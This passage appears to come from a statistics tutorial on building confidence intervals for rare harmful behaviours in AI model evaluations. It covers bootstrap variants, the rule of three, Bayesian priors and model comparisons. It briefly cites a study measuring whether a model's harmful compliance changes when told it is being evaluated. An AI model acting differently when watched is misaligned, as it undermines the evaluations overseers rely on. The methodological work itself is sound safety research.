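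The hierarchical method seems the most thorough, since it imitates both the choice of scenarios and the randomness of the model. But it counts that randomness almost twice. Suppose a scenario's true event rate is 1.5% and one of its ten conversations happened to contain an event. Its group mean of 10% already reflects the model's randomness, and drawing whole scenarios passes this variation on to the interval. Drawing conversations again within the scenario adds more. Zhou and colleagues give the size of the addition, and from it we can work out how much wider the hierarchical interval should be with k conversations per scenario and an intraclass correlation of ρ:

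hierarchical width ÷ cluster width ≈ sqrt(1 + (k − 1)(1 − ρ) ÷ (k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)))

The ratio can be as high as 1.4 when ρ is near 0 and is close to 1 when ρ is near 1. Models A and B illustrate these two cases. The second round of drawing raises the standard deviation of the resampled rates from 0.56 to 0.81 percentage points for Model A, but only from 1.25 to 1.33 for Model B.

### Two simulations that seem to disagree

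In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed measured the coverage of these methods by simulating a model that sorts items into four categories and is right 70% of the time. They simulated 2,000 evaluations for each design and drew 5,000 resamples from each evaluation. The table shows their results for 200 inputs, with five runs per input except in the first row.

| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width |
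|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap, one run per input | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Cluster | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Single-draw | 100% | 12.7 points |

Indeed recommends the cluster bootstrap, which had the narrowest intervals and almost exactly the right coverage. The single-draw intervals were no narrower than those from one run per input, so they wasted four-fifths of the runs. The hierarchical intervals were 31% wider than the cluster intervals, as the formula above predicts. The engineers also tried replacing each input's five runs with their most common answer, but coverage fell to zero because a majority vote measures a different quantity.

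D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They study agents that operate phone apps, and they recommend the hierarchical bootstrap. Their data have several levels. Each app has several scenarios, such as sending money to a contact, and each scenario has several configurations, which differ in the app's contents, visual theme or starting screen. The agent attempts each configuration several times.

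The researchers' simulation had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration, for a total of 9,720 runs. They took the success rates and the differences between scenarios from real evaluations. They simulated 200 evaluations and drew 500 resamples from each, keeping all 15 apps in every resample.

| What the bootstrap drew | Coverage of the 95% interval |
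|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling only the runs failed because random variation between runs was a minor source of error. Within an app, the scenarios' success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the average depended heavily on which eight scenarios were in the test. With thousands of runs, the intervals were narrow and usually missed the true value.

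The two studies are compatible. D'Oro and colleagues added resampling levels from the bottom up, so they never tested Indeed's preferred method, which resamples whole scenarios and keeps their runs unchanged. Their comparison shows that failing to resample scenarios is a serious error. Indeed's simulation shows that evaluators don't need to resample runs once they resample whole inputs.

The hierarchical method's double counting of the model's randomness also matters more for Indeed than for Meta. It matters most when inputs are nearly alike, as Indeed's were, with a ρ of about 0.025. In Meta's simulation, the scenarios differed widely and each had 81 runs, so the model's randomness added little to the error in a scenario's average, and counting it twice did little harm. Some extra width in the interval even helped, because with only eight scenarios per app, resampling whole scenarios alone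 would on average make the variance about an eighth too small.

An appendix to Meta's study supports this explanation. When the researchers simulated scenarios that did not differ at all, the hierarchical bootstrap's coverage rose to 100%, so its intervals were too wide, as in Indeed's simulation. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly on their coding test, where problems differed greatly and ρ was at least 0.59. Coverage was 93.5% to 94.8% when they resampled whole problems and 94.9% to 95.6% when they also resampled runs.

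D'Oro and colleagues also tested intervals for a single configuration with three runs. The usual formula, the Wald interval, contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, because the agents had usually failed all three runs or succeeded in all three, which leaves the interval with no width. The Wilson interval, which keeps some width even when all the runs agree, contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Bootstrapping an interval for each scenario has the same problem as the Wald interval, because resampling three identical results always gives the same average.

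Neither study tested rare events. Indeed's model was wrong 30% of the time, and the success rates of Meta's apps ranged from 16% to 62%. Good coverage at those rates doesn't carry over to harms like Model B's. If only one scenario in 40 can produce the harm, 36% of samples of 40 scenarios will include no dangerous ones. For those samples, any bootstrap would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage could be no higher than 64%.

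### When there are few scenarios

The theory behind the cluster bootstrap assumes many groups. In *Bootstrapping clustered data*, Field and Welsh (2007) showed that, under two mathematical models of grouped data, the method's variance estimates approach the true value as the number of groups grows. With few groups, the estimates can be too low. Field and Welsh also ran simulations with far fewer than 200 groups, in which the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance and the hierarchical version had too much variation.

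Formulas for clustered standard errors share this weakness. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) warn in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that with about 5 to 30 groups, standard tests using these formulas can produce too many false positives.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* compares bootstrap methods in a simulation where a classifier labeled texts by different people and was right 90% of the time on average, with ρ at about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was below 90%. The study also tested versions that add one invented person, with one correct and one incorrect label, to keep the intervals from becoming too narrow at extreme rates. With 20 people, these versions had coverage of 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical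 bootstrap. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide.

The cluster bootstrap is thus a sensible default for an evaluation with 40 or more scenarios. With fewer than about 20 scenarios and many conversations in each, the hierarchical version is probably safer. Its double counting is an error, but the error makes up for some of the variation missed by having few scenarios.

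*DelusionEval* (2026), which measures behaviors linked to delusions in conversations with chatbots, had only 18 groups, one for each participant, and each participant contributed between 3 and 99 excerpts. The study used a hierarchical bootstrap that resampled participants and then conversations, and the intervals were widest for the less common harms. It also repeated the analysis 18 times, leaving out a different participant each time, to check whether any one person was responsible for a result. All the comparisons it highlighted kept the same direction.

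The same check is quick to run on Models A and B. Without its worst scenario, Model B has one event in 390 conversations, and its rate falls from 1.5% to 0.3%. Model A's rate stays at or above 1.3% whichever scenario is left out. Reporting these figures would show readers that Model B's result depends on a single scenario.

Rare events can also make a bootstrap fail when the analysis is more complicated than a rate. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* had 20 test items with 84 responses each and fitted a regression to every resample. For harmful compliance, which was rare, the fit failed in 26 of 1,000 resamples because they contained too few harmful responses. The study dropped those resamples and relied mainly on a standard test instead. Dropping failed resamples can skew the results because they tend to be the ones with the fewest events, so a report should state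 how many were dropped.

### Whether the bootstrap is necessary

Miller notes that bootstrapping is a common way to get the standard error of an average in AI evaluation, but considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The evidence supports this view for averages. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs, intervals from a formula based on the group means had 94.7% coverage, against 95.2% for the cluster bootstrap, and were almost equally wide. For Model B, Miller's clustered formula gives a standard error of 1.25 percentage points, the same as the standard deviation of the rates in the cluster bootstrap. Miller also notes that correlated questions violate an assumption of the ordinary bootstrap too, so resampling alone does not account for the groups.

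Indeed's engineers partly agree but would still choose the bootstrap if they could use only one method. It handles skewed quantities, such as the average cost of a run, and measures for which no one has derived a formula. If evaluators go from one run per input to five, they can keep the same procedure, whereas a formula may have to be derived again.

Another objection to Miller's approach comes from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), who argue in *Position* that formulas based on the normal distribution are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but give inadequate estimates of uncertainty for smaller ones. This is a good reason to distrust the formulas in a small evaluation, but not a reason to prefer the simple bootstrap. In simulations from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, the percentile bootstrap and the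 usual formula were the least accurate methods when samples were small and rates were extreme.

For a rare harm, the bootstrap has the clear advantage of excluding impossible rates. The cluster bootstrap gives Model B an interval of 0% to 4.25%, while the clustered formula gives about −1% to 4%. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval refines the bootstrap by adjusting the percentiles for lopsided data. Indeed found that it made no measurable difference for accuracy, and warns that its corrections are least reliable with few inputs and very lopsided data, both of which are usually present with rare harms.

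### Drawing small samples from a large pool

A bootstrap resample is normally as large as the original data. Evaluators with a large pool of conversations can also draw much smaller samples to see what an evaluation of that size would have shown. They usually draw without replacement, since a real evaluation would not include the same conversation twice.

*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used resampling in a test of language models that control robots. The main evaluation had only six attempts per task. To check whether that was enough, the researchers collected 50 attempts at each of 54 task variants, 2,700 in all, with the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The score for the full pool was 34.59 out of 100. They then drew six attempts per variant at random, recalculated the score and repeated this 10,000 times. The scores averaged 34.59, but the middle 95% ranged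 from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six recorded attempts at each variant gave 36.55, about two points above the score for the full pool.

The score from an evaluation with six attempts per task could thus easily be three points too high or too low. In the main evaluation, Qwen scored 31.39, beating a published result of 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra, which used different control software. The pool came from a slightly different setup, in which the model also received depth measurements, but the range suggests that chance could account for the 2.4-point gap.

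Such a range measures distance from the pool's average, not the true average. It shrinks to zero as the sample size approaches the pool size, because every sample of all 50 attempts is the same. Samples of six make the range about 6% too narrow, which hardly matters, but samples of 40 would make it less than half as wide as it should be. A pool should therefore be many times larger than the samples drawn from it.

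Evaluators can use the same method to compare designs. Suppose that they could afford only 120 conversations per model instead of 400. They could keep all 40 scenarios and hold three conversations in each, or keep 12 scenarios with ten conversations each. Drawing both kinds of sample from the existing data gives the chance that each model would have shown no harm at all:

| Design | Model A shows no event | Model B shows no event |
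|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, 3 conversations each | 12% | 6% |
| 12 scenarios, 10 conversations each | 10% | 48% |

The designs are about equally good for Model A. For Model B, a sample of only 12 scenarios would miss the harm almost half of the time. In another 30% of cases, the sample would include the worst scenario and show a rate of at least 4.2%, nearly three times the rate in the full data. Developers who have a large pool of conversations with an earlier model can do this calculation before they test the next one, if the pool has enough scenarios to include the dangerous ones.

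## Intervals when there are few events or none

When an evaluation finds no harm, the bootstrap can't show how common the harm might be, because it only resamples conversations that the evaluators already have. If none of 400 conversations contains an event, every resample has zero events and both ends of the interval are 0%. Drawing more resamples, or drawing whole scenarios instead of single conversations, gives the same interval.

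If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 100 independent trials contain no event is 0.99^100, or 37%. The percentile bootstrap, the version described so far, then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed 63%. Its actual coverage is almost exactly 63%, because its interval contains 1% whenever there are between one and five events. If the true rate is 0.1%, an evaluation of 400 trials contains no event 67% of the time, which limits coverage to 33%.

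Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found the same failure when the rate is close to 100%. For a simulated classifier that was right 95% of the time, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 38% with 10 trials and 66% with 20. These figures are close to the probabilities that samples of those sizes contain at least one error (40% and 64%).

### The rule of three

After a result of zero, evaluators can still work out which event rates would make that result surprising. The chance of no event in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit:

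(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and the usual reference for it is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It rearranges the earlier formula for the number of trials needed to see an event. After 0 events in 400 trials, the upper limit is 3/400, or 0.75%. If the true rate were higher, 400 trials would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time.

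The exact formula is more accurate for small groups. After 0 events in 10 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. A scenario with ten harmless conversations in testing could therefore lead to harm in about a quarter of its conversations overall. To be 95% confident that the limits for all 40 scenarios hold at once, evaluators can divide the 5% error rate by 40 (a Bonferroni correction). This raises the limit after 0 events in 10 trials to 49%.

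These limits are one-sided, meaning the whole 5% chance of error is at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, and its upper end after 0 in 400 is 0.92%. Reports should state which kind they use.

The rule also assumes independent trials. If 400 conversations came from 40 scenarios and were as strongly correlated as Model B's, the effective sample size would be about 92 and the limit would be 3.3%. But evaluators who have seen no events cannot estimate the correlation, because a model that is safe everywhere and a model with a few dangerous scenarios outside the sample would both produce no events. They can get a limit that holds for any correlation by counting each scenario as a single trial. The chance of at least one event in a scenario's ten conversations is never lower than the chance in one conversation, so an upper limit on the rate per scenario is also an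 upper limit on the rate per conversation. With no events in 40 scenarios, the exact limit is 7.2%.

When none of 400 conversations shows harm, the upper limit on the rate is between 0.75% and 7.2%, depending on how concentrated the harm is in particular scenarios. In the earlier case where one scenario in 40 causes harm half the time, the true rate is 1.25%. Evaluators whose 40 scenarios happened to include no dangerous one would observe no harm. If they then applied the rule of three to the 400 conversations, they would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 0.75%.

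### Wilson, exact and Beta intervals

Three other intervals work both for zero events and for a few. The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the usual formula's standard error of zero. It tests each possible true rate p, using the standard error that p would imply, and keeps every p that is within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. With r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, the result is

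center = (r + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × sqrt(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 6 events in 400 trials, the interval runs from 0.7% to 3.2%. With no events, the lower end is 0% and the upper end is z² ÷ (n + z²), or 0.95% for 400 trials.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which the observed number of events or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which the observed number or fewer would occur equally often. For 6 events in 400, this gives 0.6% to 3.2%. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage is never below 95%, but the coverage is usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary.

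The third interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each event rate was before the evaluation, and updates it with the results. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

Beta(a + events, b + trials without an event)

The parameters a and b of the beta prior act like a events and b harmless trials already observed. With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally plausible. After 6 events in 400 trials, the posterior is Beta(7, 395), and its middle 95% runs from 0.7% to 3.2%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior was reasonable.

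The last column of the table gives each method's coverage for 100 independent trials at a true rate of 1%.

| Two-sided 95% interval | 6 in 400 | 0 in 400 | 0 in 10 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.3% to 2.7% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.5% to 2.75% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0.7% to 3.2% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 28% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 3.2% | 0% to 0.92% | 0% to 31% | 98% |
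| Beta, uniform prior | 0.7% to 3.2% | 0.01% to 0.92% | 0.2% to 28% | 92% |

In this example, the methods also err in opposite directions. The Wilson and Beta intervals miss the true rate only when there are three or more events, and then they overstate the harm. When the usual formula and the bootstrap miss it, this is nearly always because there were no events, which makes the model look perfectly safe.

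The Wilson interval is less reliable in very small groups. With ten trials and a true rate of 1.5%, its coverage is 86%, because a single event puts its lower end at 1.8%, above the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage in the same case is 99%. Anglin recommends a simpler relative of Wilson's method, the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two events and two harmless trials and then applies the usual formula. It did well in Anglin's simulations, where true rates were between 5% and 95%. After 0 events in 400 trials, however, it gives −0.2% to 1.2%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the safest of these choices for rare harms in small groups.

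### Simulations with 3 to 100 trials

The best-known comparison of these methods for language models is *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the usual formula is based. The researchers drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They then calculated intervals by each method and counted how many contained the true rate.

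Intervals from the usual formula and the bootstrap had coverage well below the target in small evaluations. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Beta interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the target at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide.

In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues divided the questions into groups with different success rates. Neither the usual formula nor Miller's clustered version had the right coverage when there was little data. Only one method had the right coverage at every sample size, a Bayesian model that estimated both the average success rate and how much the groups differed.

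These results understate the problem for rare harms. When rates are drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, only 2% of them fall within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, so the average coverage of 92.5% mostly describes rates at which the usual formula works fairly well. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1%, the formula's coverage is 63%, as the table shows. The researchers repeated the test with other distributions and with fixed success rates, but the most extreme fixed rate was 95%, which corresponds to a harm that occurs in 5% of trials.

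The main simulations also gave the Bayesian methods an advantage. If true rates come from a uniform distribution, 95% intervals based on a uniform prior are mathematically guaranteed to have 95% coverage on average. The tests with other distributions are therefore more informative. In those tests, the Beta intervals tended to be too wide in small evaluations, while the Bayesian model for grouped questions kept coverage close to 95%. This is good evidence for using such methods at moderate rates, but it does not establish their coverage at 1% or 0.1%.

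### How much the prior decides

With few events, the choice of prior can matter as much as the data. The most common alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, which sets a and b to ½ and so puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. The table compares the two, using one-sided limits for the rows with no events.

| Result | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 400, 95% interval | 0.7% to 3.2% | 0.6% to 3.1% |
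| 0 in 400, upper 95% limit | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 0 in 400, average of the posterior | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| 0 in 10, upper 95% limit | 24% | 17% |

The two priors give nearly the same answer after six events. After no events, the uniform prior's upper limit is about one and a half times the other prior's, and its average is twice as high. Both priors are meant to be neutral, and the data provide no way to choose between them.

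A developer could also base a prior on earlier models. Suppose that those models had about one event per thousand trials, which the developer represents as Beta(1, 999). The upper limit would be 0.30% before any trials of the new model and 0.21% after no events in 400 trials, so the low limit comes mostly from the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones.

Researchers disagree about whether to use such information. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, so that the results determine the error bars, and warn that a subjective prior can be arbitrary and bias the answer. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) respond to the usual complaint that priors are subjective. They argue that an analyst has to state a prior openly, so others can criticize it, and that it is often unreasonable to treat all levels of performance as equally likely.

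Under a uniform prior, a rate between 50% and 51% is as plausible as one between 0% and 1%. That is implausible for a rare harm that developers have trained a model to avoid. A prior concentrated near zero is more realistic, but it assumes much of what the evaluation is supposed to test. Evaluators who find no events can report the exact upper limit, which needs no prior, and give any Bayesian result under at least two priors.

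### A few events in a few groups

Intervals are harder to calculate when the events come from only a few groups. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, the study whose bootstrap lost 26 of its 1,000 resamples, the model OLMo-3-Instruct gave 840 responses to 20 test items, and 48 of the responses (5.7%) complied with a harmful request. One item accounted for 29 of those 48. Without that item, the rate would have been 2.4%.

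The researchers tested whether the later stages of training had changed how the model responds to being told that a prompt is part of a safety evaluation. For harmful compliance, a standard test with clustered errors gave a p-value of 0.025. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) When they resampled the 20 items, the p-value rose to 0.18, which would not normally count as clear evidence of a change.

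They attribute the difference to unstable standard errors in resamples with very few harmful responses, and keep 0.025 as their main result. In their favor, the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples. But a resample of 20 items has a 36% chance of omitting the item with 29 harmful responses, so the instability also reflects how heavily the data depend on that item. They describe the study as a pilot and plan to use 480 items, which would address this problem better than any choice of test.

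Anglin offers two remedies for grouped data. One is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula, after reducing it slightly to allow for the small number of groups:

adjusted sample size = effective sample size × (1.96 ÷ t)²

Here t is the value that replaces 1.96 when there are few groups, and it is 2.02 for 40 scenarios and 2.09 for 20. Model B's effective sample size falls from 92 to 86, and the Wilson interval becomes 0.3% to 6.8%. This method allows for a considerably higher rate than the cluster bootstrap, which gave 0% to 4.25%. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the groups had coverage of about 65%, and the adjusted intervals had coverage close to 95%.

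The other remedy is to add invented data before bootstrapping. For independent trials, Anglin adds one trial with an event and one without, then resamples. If there were no events in 400 real trials, this gives an interval from 0% to 0.75%. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1%, the interval contains the true rate more than 99% of the time. Adding two trials of each kind overcorrected in Anglin's tests. For grouped data, the two invented trials form their own group, as in the simulations described earlier.

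The invented group keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width, but it adds no information about how concentrated the harm is. If 40 scenarios with ten conversations each have no events, the cluster version of this bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to about 0.8%, and the hierarchical version gives one from 0% to about 1%. In the earlier case, where one scenario in 40 is dangerous and the true rate is 1.25%, both intervals would miss the true rate whenever the sample contained no dangerous scenario. Anglin tested the grouped version only at an error rate of 10%, so its coverage for rare harms is unknown.

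### Sharing information between scenarios

Hierarchical Bayesian models use the results from all scenarios to improve the estimate for each one. HiBayES, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits such models to evaluation results. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

The principle is called partial pooling. Like the correction for regression toward the mean described earlier, it moves each scenario's own result part of the way toward the overall rate. In one common version, which assumes that the scenarios' event rates follow a Beta distribution, the estimate is approximately

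estimate for a scenario = (its events + m × overall rate) ÷ (its conversations + m)

Adding m to the model has the same effect as adding m conversations with events at the overall rate to each scenario. Since m equals 1/ρ − 1, the model pools the scenarios less when they differ more. For Model A, ρ is about zero, so m is extremely large and every scenario gets an estimate of about 1.5%. This is sensible because the spread of Model A's events looks like chance.

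For Model B, the answer depends on where m comes from:

| m | Corresponding ρ | Scenario with 5 events in 10 | Scenario with 0 events in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.37 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5.9% | 1.4% |

The first row uses Model B's own ρ, and the dangerous scenario still stands out. The other rows show what could happen if the evaluators took ρ from an earlier model whose scenarios were all similar, or used a prior that allowed only small differences. With m at 100, a scenario that caused harm in half of its conversations would get an estimate of 5.9%, and part of its risk would be attributed to the harmless scenarios. Partial pooling hides a dangerous scenario when the statistical model gives large differences between scenarios a low probability and each scenario has too few conversations to outweigh that assumption.

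The example priors in HiBayES would strongly affect estimates of rare event rates. They suit the capability tests that Luettgau and colleagues analyze, in which success rates near 50% are common. In the comparison of two models, the prior gives a 95% probability that the overall rate is between 12% and 88%. Applied to a single event rate, it would produce an estimate of about 1.1% after no events in 400 trials, which is above the rule of three's upper limit of 0.75%. The prior for differences between groups is narrow, with a typical spread of about 0.1 in log(p ÷ (1 − p)). If the spread stayed at 0.1 around an overall rate of 1.5%, the estimate for Model B's worst scenario would be only 1.6%.

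Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model and checking whether they look plausible. This would reveal the problem, and evaluators of a rare harm could then choose a prior centered near 1% that also allows for scenarios with far higher rates.

The distribution assumed for the differences between scenarios also matters. When Luettgau and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of 165 tasks, the agents usually succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own probability drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted these results better than a model without that variation, and they recommend it for evaluations of agents. It also suits a harm like Model B's, because a Beta distribution can put most scenarios near 0% and a few much higher.

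Not pooling at all causes the opposite problem. Longjohn and colleagues give each prompt its own Beta posterior and then calculate summaries, such as how many prompts exceed a threshold. This prevents an average from hiding one extreme prompt, and the prior matters little when there are many responses per prompt. With only ten conversations per scenario, however, a uniform prior adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to each of the 40 scenarios. Model B's average rate would be estimated as 46/480, or 9.6%, instead of 1.5%. The posterior would also imply that about 14 scenarios had event rates above 10%, although only two had any events.

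Partial pooling is therefore the better choice for estimating the overall rate or comparing ordinary scenarios. To find dangerous scenarios, evaluators should also publish the raw counts and read the transcripts of any scenario with several events. A Bayesian model can also be less cautious than a standard test. In the study with 20 test items, a model that pooled the items gave a narrower interval for the effect on harmful compliance than the standard test did. The researchers suspect this is partly because their fitting method understates extreme possibilities.

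### Re-splitting one pool of data

The rule of three sets too low an upper limit on risk if the trials are repeated analyses of the same data. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that lets a model decline questions when it is unsure, in order to keep its error rate on the questions it answers below 10%. The researchers randomly split 1,172 science questions in half, set the method's thresholds on one half, and measured the error rate on the other. They repeated this 500 times.

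For two of the three models, the error rate never exceeded 10%. Salem and colleagues apply the rule of three and conclude that this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3/500, or about 0.6%. They describe this as an upper bound, not as proof that violations never occur.

The 500 splits are independent random draws from all the possible ways to divide these 1,172 questions, so it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than about 0.6% of the possible splits would show a violation. The calculation does not bound the chance of a violation with new questions, because every split uses the same questions and the same model answers, and any two test halves share about half of their questions. An earlier version of the study used 50 splits, which gave a limit of 6%. Increasing the number to 500 lowered the limit tenfold without adding any questions, and 50,000 splits could lower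 it to 0.006%.

The share of splits of an existing pool that exceed a given event rate can differ widely from the share of new evaluations that would. Suppose that evaluators want to know how often an evaluation of 200 conversations would find an event rate above 3%, which would take at least seven events. They split Model B's 400 conversations in half 500 times, and no half exceeds 3%, because the whole pool contains only six events. In the case with one dangerous scenario in 40, however, a new evaluation with 20 scenarios and ten conversations in each would exceed 3% about 14% of the time.

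## Comparing models and reporting the result

Suppose Model A's developers train a new version and run it on the same 40 scenarios, with ten conversations in each. Of the 400 conversations, 1 is harmful, compared with 6 for the old version. The observed rate has fallen from 1.5% to 0.25%, but with so few harmful conversations, the drop could be due to chance.

### Fisher's exact test and the ratio of two rates

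With Fisher's exact test, evaluators take the total number of events as given and calculate how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally safe models. If there are t events in all, and the models had n₁ and n₂ conversations, the chance that exactly x of the events belong to the first model is

P(x) = C(n₁, x) × C(n₂, t − x) ÷ C(n₁ + n₂, t)

For 7 events and two groups of 400, this is almost the same as tossing a coin seven times. A split of 6 to 1 or worse, in either direction, has a probability of 12%, so the p-value is 0.12 and the evidence for an improvement is weak. A split of 5 to 0 gives 0.06, and 6 to 0 gives 0.03. With equal numbers of conversations, this test therefore can't show a clear difference between two models that produce five or fewer events in total.

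The p-value gives no idea of how large the difference is. For that, evaluators can divide one rate by the other and calculate a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × sqrt(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two event counts. The new version's rate is 0.17 times the old one's, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.4, so the new version could be fifty times safer or somewhat more dangerous. When events are rare, the terms containing n hardly matter, and the precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of events. One event against six would give nearly the same interval even if each model had had a million conversations.

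A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the two versions are equally safe either. Developers who only need to know that a new version is no worse can decide beforehand how large an increase they would tolerate, then check whether the interval excludes it. Here the interval excludes an increase of more than about 40%.

The formula fails if one model has no events, because it would divide by zero. Evaluators can then use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval for a proportion. If all six events belong to the old version, the new version's share of events is 0 out of 6, and the upper limit for that share is 46%. The upper limit for the ratio is therefore 0.46 ÷ 0.54, or 0.85.

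Both methods assume that conversations are independent. Suppose a new version of Model B also had no events. Fisher's test would again give a p-value of 0.03 for 6 events to 0, but Model B's events came from only two scenarios. If the evaluators count each scenario once, the new version does better in both scenarios where the versions differ. With two equally safe versions, both differences would go the same way half of the time, so the p-value is 0.5. The same calculation for Model A's six scenarios gives 0.03.

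### Giving both models the same scenarios

Evaluators usually run both models on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. This removes the luck of having given one model harder scenarios than the other. How much it helps depends on the correlation between the two models' results:

conversations needed with pairing ≈ conversations needed without it × (1 − correlation)

Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed on ordinary benchmarks, because models tend to get the same questions right. Across 40 pairs of results on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found a median reduction by a factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

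For rare harms, the correlation is usually much closer to zero. If both models are like the earlier case, where half of all scenarios have a 3% event rate and the rest are safe, the correlation is 0.015 with one conversation per scenario, so pairing reduces the number of conversations needed by only 1.5%. If each model has 6 events in 400 such conversations, neither model has an event in at least 388 of the 400 pairs, and those pairs give no evidence about which model is safer. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which exactly one model had an event. If no pair has events from both models, the exact version of the test gives almost the same p-value as Fisher's test.

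Pairing is more useful when the same few scenarios produce harmful responses from both models, as may happen with two versions of one model. If both versions' harm were as concentrated as Model B's and occurred in the same scenarios, the correlation between their group means would be about 0.86 with ten conversations per scenario. Pairing would then remove most of the uncertainty about the difference between the versions.

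The paired bootstrap works in either case. It is a cluster bootstrap in which each resample uses the same scenarios for both models and gives the difference between their rates. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) applies the method to 296 harmful behaviors that recur across models and languages. Each of its 20,000 resamples draws whole behaviors and keeps every model's results for them.

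If Model A's six scenarios and Model B's two don't overlap, the paired bootstrap gives an interval of −2.25 to 3.25 percentage points for the difference (B minus A). The standard error is 1.43 points, compared with 1.39 if the evaluators ignore the pairing. If both of Model B's scenarios were also among Model A's six, the paired standard error would be 1.13 points.

With only 40 scenarios, the bootstrap interval for Models A and B is probably a little too narrow. Multiplying the standard error of 1.43 by 2.02, the t value for 40 groups, gives a slightly wider interval of ±2.9 points. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many kinds of interval for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. For paired yes-or-no results, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds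 one invented pair in each direction before applying the usual formula. For 400 scenarios with one conversation each, and 6 events against 0, it gives a difference of 0.1 to 2.9 points. The simulations covered one result per item, so they do not directly test designs like the one for Models A and B.

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali. It resamples matched pairs of prompts and applies McNemar's exact test. In two cases a model refused all 100 prompts, so the study replaces the bootstrap interval with a Wilson interval of 96% to 100%.

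### How many conversations a comparison takes

Before running a comparison, evaluators should work out whether it could detect the difference they care about. Power is the probability that a test will find a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent conversations needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

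The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To tell 1.5% from 3%, the formula gives about 1,530 conversations per model. If each scenario is run ten times and the design effect is 4.4, as for Model B, the number rises to about 6,700 conversations, or 670 scenarios. Evaluators who can easily write more scenarios would do better to run 1,530 of them once each.

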